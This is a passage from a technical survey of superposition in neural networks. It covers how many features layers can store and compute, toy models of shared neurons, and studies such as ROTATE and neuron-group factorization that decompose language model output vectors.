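With a million features, 4,096 dimensions, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this guarantees accurate readings for up to 26 active features, provided they were chosen without regard to their directions. By a rough calculation, an adversary could cause a false reading with only eight. Among a million random directions, the eight that overlap most with a given absent feature each overlap with it by about 0.07, for a total of about 0.56, which exceeds ε.

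Twenty-six is well below the several hundred active directions that SAEs can find on a token. The formula is somewhat conservative, but a model of this width with 300 active features would still have to arrange its directions better than chance, tolerate many false readings, or use a more elaborate method to read its features.

The search in the last row of the table is too elaborate for one neuron. Garg and colleagues prove that adding a neuron's offset and nonlinear function to a linear readout does not let it handle significantly more features in the worst case. The pair of features in one dimension is consistent with this, because the ReLU readout there was right on average but wrong whenever both features were active. Several layers together can do more, and Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out step-by-step searches of this kind. A language model could therefore hold features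 too densely packed for a linear probe or an ordinary SAE to recover.

### Too few dimensions or too few neurons

The shortage described so far is of dimensions, and it doesn't by itself explain why a neuron's output vector carries several features. Dimensions and neurons are easy to confuse because many papers call the dimensions of any layer its neurons.

Suppose the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B carries 100,000 features and its 32 MLP layers write all of them, about 3,100 per layer. The features' directions must overlap, since the stream has only 4,096 dimensions. But each layer has 14,336 neurons, more than four times the number of features it writes, so every feature could have its own neuron. That neuron's output vector would be exactly the feature's direction, and would overlap slightly with thousands of other features without being a mixture of them.

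Suppose instead that one layer has to write 20,000 features. With 14,336 neurons, at least one neuron must write more than one feature, and widening the stream would not change that. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls the shortage of dimensions representational superposition and the shortage of neurons computational superposition. Representational superposition is a form of compression, and its interference depends only on dot products. Computational superposition also involves the neurons' nonlinear functions, which add interference that is harder to predict.

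Whether a layer has enough neurons depends on how many features it writes. That number may be far smaller than the number in the residual stream, because token embeddings and attention layers also write features, and each MLP layer can leave earlier ones in place. Mixture-of-experts models have far more neurons per dimension, which eases the shortage of neurons but not the shortage of dimensions. If a lack of neurons is the main cause of mixed output vectors, these models should have fewer mixed vectors.

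A layer doesn't strictly need 20,000 unmixed neurons to write 20,000 features. It can write "blue square" by firing one neuron for "blue" and another for "square", if later layers treat the combination as a feature. A gated neuron can also write one feature when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, as long as the two features have opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues found opposite directions for features that never occur together, so a layer of gated neurons could in principle write up to twice as many features as it has neurons without mixing any.

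If a layer has more features to write than these devices can cover, some of its neurons must write more than one feature. We can infer very little about any particular neuron from this counting argument. In the example with 20,000 features and ordinary neurons, 14,335 neurons could write one feature each and a single neuron could write the remaining 5,665. That would be useless in practice, but the argument doesn't rule it out. We also can't tell from the argument whether the features that share a neuron are related.

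The toy networks cannot fill this gap because each feature in them enters through its own column of W. The network can therefore write any feature without writing another, which a shared neuron in an MLP layer cannot do.

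## How shared neurons compute and write several features

A neuron that writes three features in fixed proportions can still help write just one of them. This requires several neurons that share the wanted feature to fire together, and a later step to remove everything else they write.

### Six features in four neurons

Suppose an MLP layer has four neurons, A, B, C and D, and has to pass on six features. Each feature is named after a pair of neurons, giving AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. A neuron reads the three features that have its letter in their names, and its activation is the number of them present. It writes the same three features, each with weight 1, into a space with six dimensions, one per feature. Neuron A's output vector is then (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), with the features in the order above. The feature directions are all perpendicular, so the space has enough dimensions for the features,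 but the layer has too few neurons to give each feature its own.

| Present | Activations of A, B, C, D | AB | AC | AD | BC | BD | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AB and AC | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| AB and CD | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When only feature AB is present, neurons A and B fire. Both write AB, so it scores 2. Four other features each get a contribution from only one of these neurons, so they score 1. If a later layer subtracts 1 from every score and applies ReLU, AB ends at 1 and every other feature at 0.

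The scheme fails when features occur together. When AB and AC are present, the same threshold also lets through AD and BC, at half the strength of the true features. When AB and CD are present, all six features score 2, although four of them are absent. No other threshold would help in this case, because AC with BD, or AD with BC, would produce the same four activations.

How often features occur together depends on their sparsity. If each feature is present on 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others, 97.5 percent of the inputs that contain any feature contain only one. If each is present on 20 percent of inputs, the figure drops to 53 percent.

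Each of the four output vectors mixes several features, so a neuron that fires for one feature also writes two wrong ones. The layer still works on most inputs because the wrong contributions rarely add up on the same feature.

Elhage and colleagues found a slightly larger version of this arrangement in a trained network with five neurons and ten features. When each feature was present on more than about half of the inputs, every neuron served a single feature. When each feature was present on 4 percent of inputs or fewer, every feature corresponded to a pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. These results come from the best of 1,000 training runs at each level of sparsity, although typical runs often gave similar results.

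### Absolute values

That network only had to reproduce its inputs, not compute new functions of them. A layer performs computation in superposition when it computes more nonlinear functions of its inputs than its neurons could compute separately. Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network can learn to do this by training one to output the absolute value of each input. A ReLU layer normally needs two neurons for each absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three inputs and six neurons, the trained network used two neurons per input in this way.

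They then trained networks with 100 inputs of decreasing importance and only 40 neurons, enough to handle 20 inputs separately. When inputs were nonzero at least 30 percent of the time, each neuron handled one input. At 3 percent, a few neurons handled many of the less important inputs, and at 0.1 percent, every neuron handled many. In between, many neurons had a large weight for one input and small weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from one input, so a list of its top examples would make the neuron appear to have a single function.

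In one network with only a little sharing, the researchers traced how the shared neurons worked. One type of neuron had input weights 2 and −½ for two inputs, and output weights ½ and 2 for the corresponding outputs:

a = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂), adding ½a to output 1 and 2a to output 2

If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the activation is 2. The neuron adds 1 to output 1, which is correct, and 4 to output 2, which should be 0. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is −1, the activation is ½, and the neuron adds the correct 1 to output 2 but only ¼ to output 1. With equal weights, each input would have added 1 to the other's output, so the unequal weights reduce the error in output 1 but increase the error in output 2.

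Another neuron corrects the large error by firing when x₁ is positive and subtracting a large amount from output 2. For example, if it subtracts 5, output 2 becomes −1, which the network's output ReLU changes to 0. However, the network can lose x₂ when both inputs are present. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the shared neuron adds 5 to output 2, the inhibiting neuron subtracts 5, and the result is 0 instead of 1.

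Elhage and colleagues could not account for every weight in this network, but the part they explained shows that a single output vector can be misleading. The shared neuron responds most strongly to x₁, but the larger part of its output vector goes to output 2. Someone looking at its top examples would infer a different function from someone looking at its output vector, and neither would see that another neuron cancels most of what the shared neuron writes to output 2.

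### All pairs at once

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed a layer that shares its neurons much more heavily. Its inputs are m yes-or-no features, of which at most s are present at a time. For every pair of features, the layer computes whether both are present (their logical AND). A separate neuron could handle each pair, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, but 1,000 features would then require 499,500 neurons.

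In the shared design, each neuron instead reads a random selection of the inputs, all with weight 1, and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two of its inputs are present. The readout for whether features j and k are both present is the average activation of all the neurons that read both.

Take 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, and let each neuron read any given input with a probability of 5 percent. About 25 neurons then read both members of any given pair. If four features are present, the expected readings are:

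| Members of the pair present | Other features present | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 1.10 |
| One | 3 | 0.15 |
| Neither | 4 | 0.01 |

The errors come from neurons that also read some of the other features present. A threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer for the great majority of pairs, but because each reading averages only 25 neurons, an occasional reading will fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

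This becomes an ordinary MLP layer if each pair gets its own direction in the residual stream and the readout weights serve as output vectors. A typical neuron reads 50 inputs, which form 1,225 pairs, so its output vector is a sum of 1,225 feature directions. Its cosine similarity with any one of them is about 1/√1,225, or 0.029. That is not far above the 0.016 typical of random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, so comparing the output vector with one feature at a time would not reveal which features it carries.

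This design therefore predicts that an output vector will not carry just two or three recognisable features. Hänni and colleagues expect that in networks that rely heavily on superposition, few features will be confined to one neuron or a handful of neurons. If output vectors in language models have short decompositions, they would fit a scheme like the six-feature example better than this one.

### How many neurons the design needs

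The abstract of the paper by Hänni and colleagues gives a width of about m^(2/3) neurons for computing all pairs in one layer. The theorems in the paper give different figures for different tasks, with ε as the largest error allowed in a reading:

| Task | Neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors |
|---|---|
| All pairs in one layer, each input on its own coordinate | 1/ε² |
| All pairs in one layer, inputs in overlapping directions | √m/ε² |
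| Any sparse circuit of yes-or-no features, m wide and many layers deep | m^(2/3) × s² |

The m^(2/3) figure is for deep circuits, which need extra layers to correct errors before they build up. It also holds for a single layer, but the smaller figure of √m is enough there. The survey by Shi and colleagues follows the theorems.

The logarithmic factors are large. The full expression for the top row of the table is (log m)⁸/ε², and Shi and colleagues point out that for a million inputs (log₂ m)⁸ is about 25 billion. That is fewer than the 500 billion neurons needed to give each pair its own, but far more than any MLP layer has. The theorem shows how slowly the required number of neurons grows, but it can't be used to estimate how many ANDs a real layer could compute.

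Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a minimum size for networks that compute many ANDs. Suppose we want to make a network compute any list of m′ ANDs, in any order, by changing only its weights. The same ANDs can be put in m′! orders, and each order needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(m′!) bits, which is roughly m′ log₂ m′. If the network has a fixed number of layers, each with n × n weights of a fixed precision, then n² must grow at least in proportion to m′ log m′.

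This limits n neurons to computing on the order of n²/log n features. For the 14,336 neurons in an MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B, that would be about 15 million, give or take an unknown constant factor. Computing features therefore takes many more neurons than storing them as nearly perpendicular directions. The limit also holds if the network may give wrong answers on some fraction of the inputs.

Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to this minimum, with about √m′ log m′ neurons. When each input is used in only a few ANDs, they assign each AND its own random set of neurons, called an output channel. Both inputs feed every neuron in the set, and a bias of −1 keeps the neurons' output at zero unless both inputs are present. The sets overlap, like the pairs of neurons in the six-feature example, and further steps remove the resulting noise completely. The basic version allows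 only two inputs to be present at once, and the number of neurons needed grows exponentially as more are allowed.

The all-pairs layer's number of outputs grows much faster than the square of its number of neurons. Shi and colleagues explain that this is consistent with the limit because the two results concern different tasks. Computing all pairs is one fixed task, so the weights don't have to encode which ANDs to compute. The limit applies to a network that must be able to compute any given list of ANDs. Language models are probably closer to this case, because a model needs to recognise "Michael" followed by "Jordan" but not most other pairs of names.

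Sharing can also cause errors to cluster. In the six-feature example, one input produced four false features at once. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies this clustering for the all-pairs task in a setting where every AND has its own neuron and only dimensions are scarce. Making the expected number of errors vanish can take twice as many dimensions as making all outputs correct on nearly every input, because the rare failures involve many errors each. The threshold matters even more. Pairs with one member present far outnumber pairs with both, so the best threshold is above the midpoint of 1.5, and using it can cut the number of dimensions needed by up to three-quarters. For ten features present out of a million, the paper's approximate formulas for the expected number of errors give about 2,600 dimensions with the midpoint and 1,500 with the best threshold.

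### The dispute over 50 neurons and 100 features

All of these designs were worked out on paper, so they don't show whether training would produce anything similar. A small network with 50 neurons and 100 features became the main test case for that question, and three papers in a row changed what it seemed to show. Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three, so researchers were partly correcting their own earlier work.

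*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the network to test a method for splitting a model's weights into meaningful parts. Its 100 inputs are mostly zero and otherwise between −1 and 1, and for each input x it has to output x + ReLU(x). A fixed random embedding maps the inputs into a stream of 1,000 dimensions, 50 ReLU neurons read from the stream and write to it, and the transpose of the embedding maps the stream to the outputs. The stream already carries x, so the neurons only need to add ReLU(x).

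Fifty neurons can do that perfectly for 50 inputs. If they ignore the other 50, the average squared error is 0.0833 per input, counting only cases where that input is nonzero. The trained network did better, apparently because it was computing more than 50 functions. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation. They already suspected it might differ from computation in superposition, because the solution seemed to depend less on sparsity than one would expect.

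*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traced the advantage to the embedding. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap slightly, so each input read from the stream has a little of the others mixed in. Neurons can lower the loss by taking on the extra task of correcting this mixture. To separate the two tasks, the researchers rewrote the model as a plain one-layer network that has to output ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M contains the corrections.

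When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat a loss of 0.0833 on sparse inputs. When they replaced M with random matrices, the advantage grew with the size of the entries, up to a point. They also took a network trained with M and continued its training without M, and its loss went straight back to the naive loss. They could not fully reproduce the trained network's loss from M alone, so part of the mechanism is still unexplained. But a network that really computed 100 functions should have kept its advantage when M was zero.

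In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the connection that caused the mixing. The network again handled half the inputs perfectly and ignored the rest when trained on squared error. When they changed the loss to the fourth power of the error, it handled all 100 about equally well.

The fourth power matters because it penalizes large errors more heavily than squaring does. One error of 1 and four errors of 0.5 have the same total squared error, but their fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.25. Ignoring an input causes a few large errors, whereas sharing neurons causes many small ones. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave the same kind of solution.

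Training with the fourth power produced a network that works like the six-feature example on a larger scale. Each feature has a code of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 features. A neuron's input weights are around 0.34 for these features and around −0.02 for all others. Its output weights follow nearly the same pattern, so its output vector mixes the same 10 to 12 features.

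Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked that the network uses these codes to compute its outputs. When they moved the activations that one feature produced on its own neurons to another feature's neurons, the network's strongest output switched to the other feature in every pair they tested. They also replaced all the weights with a version that keeps only the codes and three numbers (one input weight for neurons in the code, one for the rest, and an overall scale for the output). Its loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with about 28 times for a network that ignores half the inputs. Codes they designed by hand did equally well, provided that no two features shared too many neurons. Interference still affected the trained network, whose outputs were about 19 percent too small, because shrinking every output also shrinks the false ones.

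I think this is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, but the result depends on the loss, which makes it hard to extend to language models. Elhage and colleagues got shared neurons with ordinary squared error, probably because their network applied a ReLU to its outputs, which can remove false readings. This network has no such step. The two networks also differ in other ways, such as the relative importance of their inputs. A language model trains on the probability it gives to the correct next token. Small errors on implausible tokens barely change that probability, which might make up for the missing ReLU, but these experiments didn't test that.

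### What training finds and what networks use

Training doesn't necessarily find the designs that theorists propose. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on the all-pairs task, typically with 100 inputs, three present at a time, and 1,000 neurons. Each neuron in the design by Hänni and colleagues reads a small share of the inputs, but every neuron in the trained networks read every input with one of two weights, for example 0.1 or −0.25, in no apparent pattern.

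For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups according to the weights they give the two. With a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs present, the groups have these activations:

| Inputs present | Both weights 0.1 | 0.1 and −0.25 | −0.25 and 0.1 | Both −0.25 | Matching minus mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Only the one listed first | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
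| Only the one listed second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The right-hand column adds the two groups with matching weights and subtracts the two with mismatched weights. Multiplied by four, it equals the AND of the two inputs. Any other inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over the many neurons in each group.

In this solution every neuron contributes to every output. The networks used it even when they had 4,950 neurons, enough for one per pair, so sharing on this task didn't require a shortage of neurons. With ten or more inputs present at once, training more often produced worse solutions, such as adding the two inputs together.

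Other small networks came closer to the theory. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained networks on logical formulas and found that the networks represented features by codes over neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, the signs of the weights showed the output channels that Adler and Shavit had designed.

Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, used a task somewhat closer to language modelling, in which a small ReLU network has to spread its output probability over a few tokens from a large vocabulary. The network learned something very like a Bloom filter, which stores a set by switching on a few positions for each member. An item counts as a member if all its positions are on, so an item that was never stored occasionally gives a false positive because other members have together switched on all its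 positions. AB and CD produced four false features in the same way. Gibson does not have a complete explanation of the trained network and warns that a toy network gives little direct evidence about larger ones.

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the features and a task that needed them. With a language model, researchers know neither the features nor which of them later layers use. Finding a computed feature in the activations doesn't show that later layers use it, since even a random layer makes every AND readable if it is wide enough. Hänni and colleagues proved this with a readout that adds the outputs of neurons whose weights for the two inputs have the same sign and subtracts the others, which is almost the same readout Newgas found. They suggest that such by-products could explain why researchers can read arbitrary combinations of concepts from language models.

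Tests that disturb a network's activations give better evidence of how the network uses them. A network that computes in superposition over many layers has to stop small errors from building up, so small changes to its activations should have little effect on its output. Hänni and colleagues describe an experiment on GPT-2 Small that found this pattern, which they consider weak evidence for error correction. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* cites a 2026 study by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim that reports correction specific to individual features in large language models. Such correction would suggest that a model can tolerate output vectors that mix features, but it wouldn't show which features any of those vectors carries.

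## What has been found inside output vectors of language models

Researchers started studying the output vectors of trained language models by listing the tokens that individual vectors promote. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, did this for GPT-2 and for a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled ten output vectors from every layer of both models, 280 in all, and gave graduate students the 30 tokens with the highest scores in each vector's vocabulary projection. A pattern counted as a concept if at least four of the 30 tokens fitted it.

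One GPT-2 vector promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", along with "burgers" and "sushi". A vector in the Wikipedia model promoted adverbs such as "largely" and "rapidly". On average, the students found 1.1 concepts per vector in GPT-2 and 1.5 in the Wikipedia model.

People can see patterns in almost any list of words, so the researchers also made random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones. The students found an average of about half a concept per random vector. In GPT-2, 37 percent of the real vectors' top tokens fitted some concept, compared with 16 percent for random vectors. For concepts based on meaning, the figures were 25 and 4 percent. Output vectors therefore overlap with recognisable features far more than chance would produce. Raising the activations of ten chosen neurons made GPT-2's text almost 50 percent less toxic, so at least some of these vectors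 affect the model's output.

Mixed output vectors may be more common than the average of 1.1 concepts per vector indicates. The students saw only 30 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens for each vector, and most of those 30 fitted no concept. Geva and colleagues considered their counts too low, because the students had to judge word fragments without context and needed 8.5 minutes per vector.

### Shared neurons for phrases and facts

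The following year, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* provided evidence from what makes neurons fire. The researchers trained sparse probes, which are classifiers that may use only a few neurons, on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, several neurons together detected the phrase "social security", though each also responded to many unrelated phrases. This resembles the six-feature example, in which two shared neurons firing together identified one feature. The early layers also had large input weights and negative biases, which toy networks use to filter out interference. However, a neuron's input weights often reveal little about its output vector.

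Also in 2023, a team at Google DeepMind tried to reverse-engineer stored facts neuron by neuron. They used the names of about 1,500 athletes to study how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. They reduced the relevant part of the model to five MLP layers, which produced the right sport for 86 percent of the names in a filtered set.

In the simplest account involving superposition, each neuron fires for many athletes and writes all the facts about each of them. The right facts about an athlete would add up across neurons, while the wrong ones would cancel out because they differ from neuron to neuron. Three tests gave evidence against this account, including the one with nine facts about Michael Jordan, in which different neurons mattered for different facts.

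In one, the team replaced what each of the five layers passed to another with an average. Performance dropped, so the layers build on each other's results instead of each looking up facts separately. The other test measured where the model combines first names with surnames. For Michael Jordan, the team calculated

excess = a(Michael Jordan) − a(Michael, other surname) − a(other first name, Jordan) + a(neither)

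where a is a neuron's average activation on names of that kind. A neuron that simply adds up evidence from the two names has an excess of 0, while one that fires only for the full name has a positive excess. The team then traced how much of the excess in the sport prediction came from neurons that did the combining themselves and passed the result straight on. The median was about 23 percent, so earlier neurons had already done much of the work.

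The team also proposed that early layers turn each name into a distinctive code and later layers look up the sport for that code. The strict version of this idea was wrong too, because a linear probe could recover some information about the sport from the early layers, and its accuracy rose fairly smoothly across the layers. A looser version fitted the evidence but was extremely hard to disprove. The team concluded that it had "mostly failed" at its ambitious goal, since it had ruled out simple explanations without finding out how the weights produce the answer. One possible reason is that the model memorises each athlete's sport without any meaningful intermediate steps. It has to memorise each case because knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help predict which sport George Brett plays.

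The team did find one neuron with a fairly clear role. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 usually activates more strongly for baseball players than for other athletes, and a later attention head uses its output to promote "baseball" and suppress "football". When the team replaced the neuron's activation with an average, the model's loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284. This is evidence that the model uses at least the baseball component of the neuron's output vector. The neuron also fired on "External" in "External links" and on "goal" in "goalkeeping". It must write its baseball component there too, but the team didn't investigate whether the same vector carries anything else useful there. The neuron is therefore probably polysemantic, but its output vector may or may not carry several features.

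### How ROTATE splits an output vector

None of these studies divided an output vector into parts. Avrahamy and colleagues attempted this in April 2026 with ROTATE, a method that needs only the model's weights. (PISCES, an editing method, takes its directions from an SAE instead.) ROTATE looks for directions that have an extreme effect on a few tokens and almost no effect on the rest. To measure this, it projects a direction onto the vocabulary and calculates the kurtosis of the scores z:

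kurtosis = average of ((z − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. If 20 of Gemma 2's 256,000 tokens score 20 standard deviations above the mean of an otherwise bell-shaped distribution, they raise the kurtosis to nearly 12, because kurtosis uses the fourth power of each score's distance from the mean, which gives extreme scores much more weight.

Avrahamy and colleagues measured the kurtosis of OLMo 2 7B's output vectors over four trillion tokens of training. The median was near zero at the start, rose sharply early on and then levelled off, with the highest values in the middle and final layers. Since this measurement involves no search, it's good evidence that training leads many output vectors to favour small sets of tokens.

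To find the components of an output vector w, ROTATE searches for a vector v that minimises

loss = −λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The kurtosis term rewards a concentrated effect on a few tokens, and the cosine term keeps v close to w. The number λ sets the balance between them. Instead of adjusting v directly, ROTATE adjusts another vector h and reflects w in the plane at right angles to it:

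v = w − 2 (w · h / |h|²) h

This is called a Householder reflection. It keeps the length of w and can turn w into any other vector of that length, so only the loss restricts the search. Using two reflections in a row, which gives a rotation, worked no better.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Start with a random h and adjust it by gradient descent for up to 3,000 steps.
2. Save the resulting v as a component.
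3. Find the tokens with extreme scores under v, and set their scores to zero in all later searches.
4. Start again with a new random h, for up to 50 components per vector.

The masking in step 3 is essential because without it, most searches ended near the same direction. On average, 20 searches accounted for only 19 percent of a vector's length without masking, compared with 78 percent with it. These numbers are for gate weights, but the researchers report similar results for output vectors.

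### What happened when researchers removed a component

Avrahamy and colleagues tested ROTATE on 100 random neurons from each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B-it and two in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To test the output vectors, they gave the model a prompt of repeated words ("cat → cat", "hello → hello") and replaced the embedding of the next word with a scaled-up output vector. The model's continuation tended to include words related to that vector.

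The researchers counted how many of the generated tokens were among a component's top 50. They then removed that component from the output vector by subtracting (w · v)v, with v scaled to length 1, and repeated the test. The component's tokens became 87 to 90 percent less frequent on average, depending on the model and layer. When the researchers instead removed a different component of the same neuron, those tokens became 14 to 24 percent more frequent on average, with a standard deviation of 55 to 60 percentage points.

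For example, neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma responds to C code and to "it wasn't until 1817". Its output vector includes the components below. Skewness shows which end of the distribution has the extreme scores, and so which sign of activation promotes the listed tokens.

| Component | Main tokens | Skewness | Activation that promotes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "wasn't", "weren't", "didn't" | −4.1 | Negative |
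| 1 | Closing brackets and semicolons in code | +8.7 | Positive |
| 2 | Dashes and minus signs | +6.3 | Positive |
| 3 | "until", "Till", "hasta", "jusqu" | −4.2 | Negative |
| 4 | "negative", "positive" | +4.6 | Positive |
| 5 | "wait", "waiting", "waited" | −4.2 | Negative |

Tokens from component 0 made up about 18 percent of what the model generated from the whole output vector. Removing that component reduced the share to about 2 percent, while removing an unrelated component left it near 18 percent.

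### How much of the separation is built in

Masking causes part of the separation between components. Once a search has found "wasn't" and "didn't", those tokens no longer count towards the score in later searches. The components will therefore tend to favour different tokens even if those tokens belong to one feature in the model. Masking also makes it less surprising that removing one component usually leaves another's tokens in place.

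The large drop after removing a component's own direction is also partly a matter of arithmetic. The test counts the very tokens that v scores most highly, so subtracting v from w is bound to push their scores down. It can do this even if w didn't promote them to begin with. Suppose that w is (1, 0) and that a group of tokens has the direction (0, 1), so w has no component along it. A search that rewards concentrated effects might settle on v = (0.5, 0.87), which lies between the two. Removing v gives

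(1, 0) − 0.5 × (0.5, 0.87) = (0.75, −0.43)

The new vector suppresses the tokens, although the original neither promoted nor suppressed them. The drop for neuron 9005 is more convincing because the contractions made up 18 percent of the generated text before the removal. A large starting share is better evidence than a large percentage drop that a vector contains a component.

The wide spread in the other test is harder to interpret. Many pairs of components can affect each other strongly and still average near zero if their effects go in opposite directions. But the small samples may also have contributed to the spread. For each version of a vector with a component removed, the researchers ran the model ten times at each scaling, for up to eight tokens per run. An 18 percent share of 80 tokens is about 14 tokens, and random variation would typically change that by three or four. The relative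 error is larger for rarer tokens.

Avrahamy and colleagues report no test of ROTATE on random vectors, a natural control that Geva and colleagues used with their annotators. The control matters because the unembedding matrix contains many groups of similar tokens, such as "ride", "Ride" and "riding", and a direction that favours one of these groups will have high kurtosis whatever vector the search started from. The cosine term may be too weak to keep the search from ending at such a direction. A direction at right angles to w adds 1 to the loss, but with λ = 0.3, which gave the best balance in the researchers' tuning, a kurtosis of 30 lowers the loss by slightly more than 1. Component 1 of neuron 9005 has a skewness of 8.7, so its kurtosis must be at least 73.

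The researchers checked that different random starts led to similar components. For 50 neurons, the matched components from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.9. That rules out an unstable search, but a search on a random vector could be just as stable if it kept finding the same groups of tokens. The check also used gate weights, so it doesn't directly test output vectors.

There is better evidence that the components of reading weights belong to particular neurons. Another AI model was given many texts that activated a neuron. For each text, it had to pick the description of the neuron's most active component from a set that also included four descriptions from other neurons. It chose correctly 49 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. The same test doesn't work for an output vector because the neuron writes all the vector's components together.

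The researchers set a limit of 50 components in advance instead of estimating how many features each neuron has, so 50 components do not mean 50 features. A neuron that closely matches a single transcoder feature would have the same limit. The components also depend on λ. In tuning runs, the average overlap between a neuron's components (the absolute cosine similarity) was 0.13 for the best setting with λ = 0.5 and 0.46 for the best with λ = 0.1. The λ = 0.5 setting, which gave more distinct components, reconstructed the original vector less well.

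Several components may also express one broader feature. In neuron 9005, "wasn't", "until" and "wait" all suit sentences about something that happened late. Avrahamy and colleagues describe this neuron as having two functions, one for each sign of its activation. A neuron in Llama has output components for "follow", "orders" and "obedience", which look like aspects of one idea. Neuron 6528 in layer 18 of Gemma is a better candidate for a mixture of unrelated features. When its activation is positive, it promotes "mother" and "father" and suppresses "mechanical" and words about riding.

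ROTATE gives some support to the decomposition sense of encoding, though the missing control makes it hard to say how much. It does not show that the model uses the components. The output test multiplied the vector by 400 and put it at the start of the model, whereas the real neuron adds a much smaller amount in a middle layer, alongside thousands of other neurons. Later layers could ignore many of the components the test reveals. The method also finds only components that favour particular tokens, so it would miss any that carry positional information or adjust the model's confidence.

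### Features built from groups of neurons

ROTATE describes one output vector as a sum of several features. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, worked in the opposite direction and described each feature as a sum of several output vectors. They recorded the activations of all the neurons in an MLP layer on many tokens and arranged them in a table A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. They then approximated the table as a product:

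A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z describes a group of neurons that tend to fire together, with a weight for each neuron. Y contains no negative numbers and gives the strength of each group on each token. The method is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorization, and the researchers also set all but the largest weights in each group to zero. If neuron j has weight zⱼ in a group, the whole group writes the direction

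f = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₙvₙ

so the same output vector can contribute to many features, and one feature can draw on many output vectors.

To test whether these directions affect the models' behaviour, Shafran and colleagues amplified them in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B while the models continued the words "I think that". They used GPT-4o-mini to rate how well each continuation expressed the group's concept and how fluent it was. On a score combining the two ratings, the groups' directions scored higher than SAE directions in every layer tested. They often scored as high as, or higher than, directions calculated from labelled examples of the concept.

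In later layers, however, the concept labels came from the tokens at the two ends of each direction's vocabulary projection. High scores there show only that amplifying a direction produces text related to those tokens. The researchers also tried several strengths and both signs for each direction and kept the best result, but they did the same for the rival methods.

Their experiment on the days of the week says more about individual neurons. The features for Monday to Sunday shared a core set of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. The seven features had few of their main neurons in common with randomly chosen other features. In GPT-2 Large, the researchers amplified the core and each day's exclusive neurons separately and measured the change in the scores of the seven day names:

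| Neurons amplified | Change for the matching day | Change for the other days |
|---|---|---|
| Core | +4.7 to +6.0 for all seven | |
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

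The core neurons promote every day of the week, and the exclusive neurons select one day mostly by suppressing the others. Tuesday's neurons barely promote "Tuesday", so their effect comes almost entirely from suppression. The prediction depends on the groups' combined output, which is evidence that the model uses the groups. The experiment amplified whole groups on a single prompt, so it doesn't show that the model uses several separate components of any one neuron's output vector.

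It also leaves open how many features a core neuron carries. The neuron can be described as serving seven features, one for each day, or as carrying a single feature, "day of the week", which later layers combine with the contributions of other neurons. The output vector looks mixed only under the first description, but the same measurements fit both.

If features share neurons because there are too few, Elhage and colleagues' toy results suggest that the sharing should often be between features that rarely occur together. Among the main neurons that Shafran and colleagues counted, related features shared far more than unrelated ones did, which looks more like reuse of a common part. But their method could easily miss sharing caused by a shortage, because it discards small weights and they extracted only 100 to 400 features per layer. Four hundred features would be far too few to cause a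 shortage of neurons in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B, so whether the layer has one depends on the features they didn't extract.

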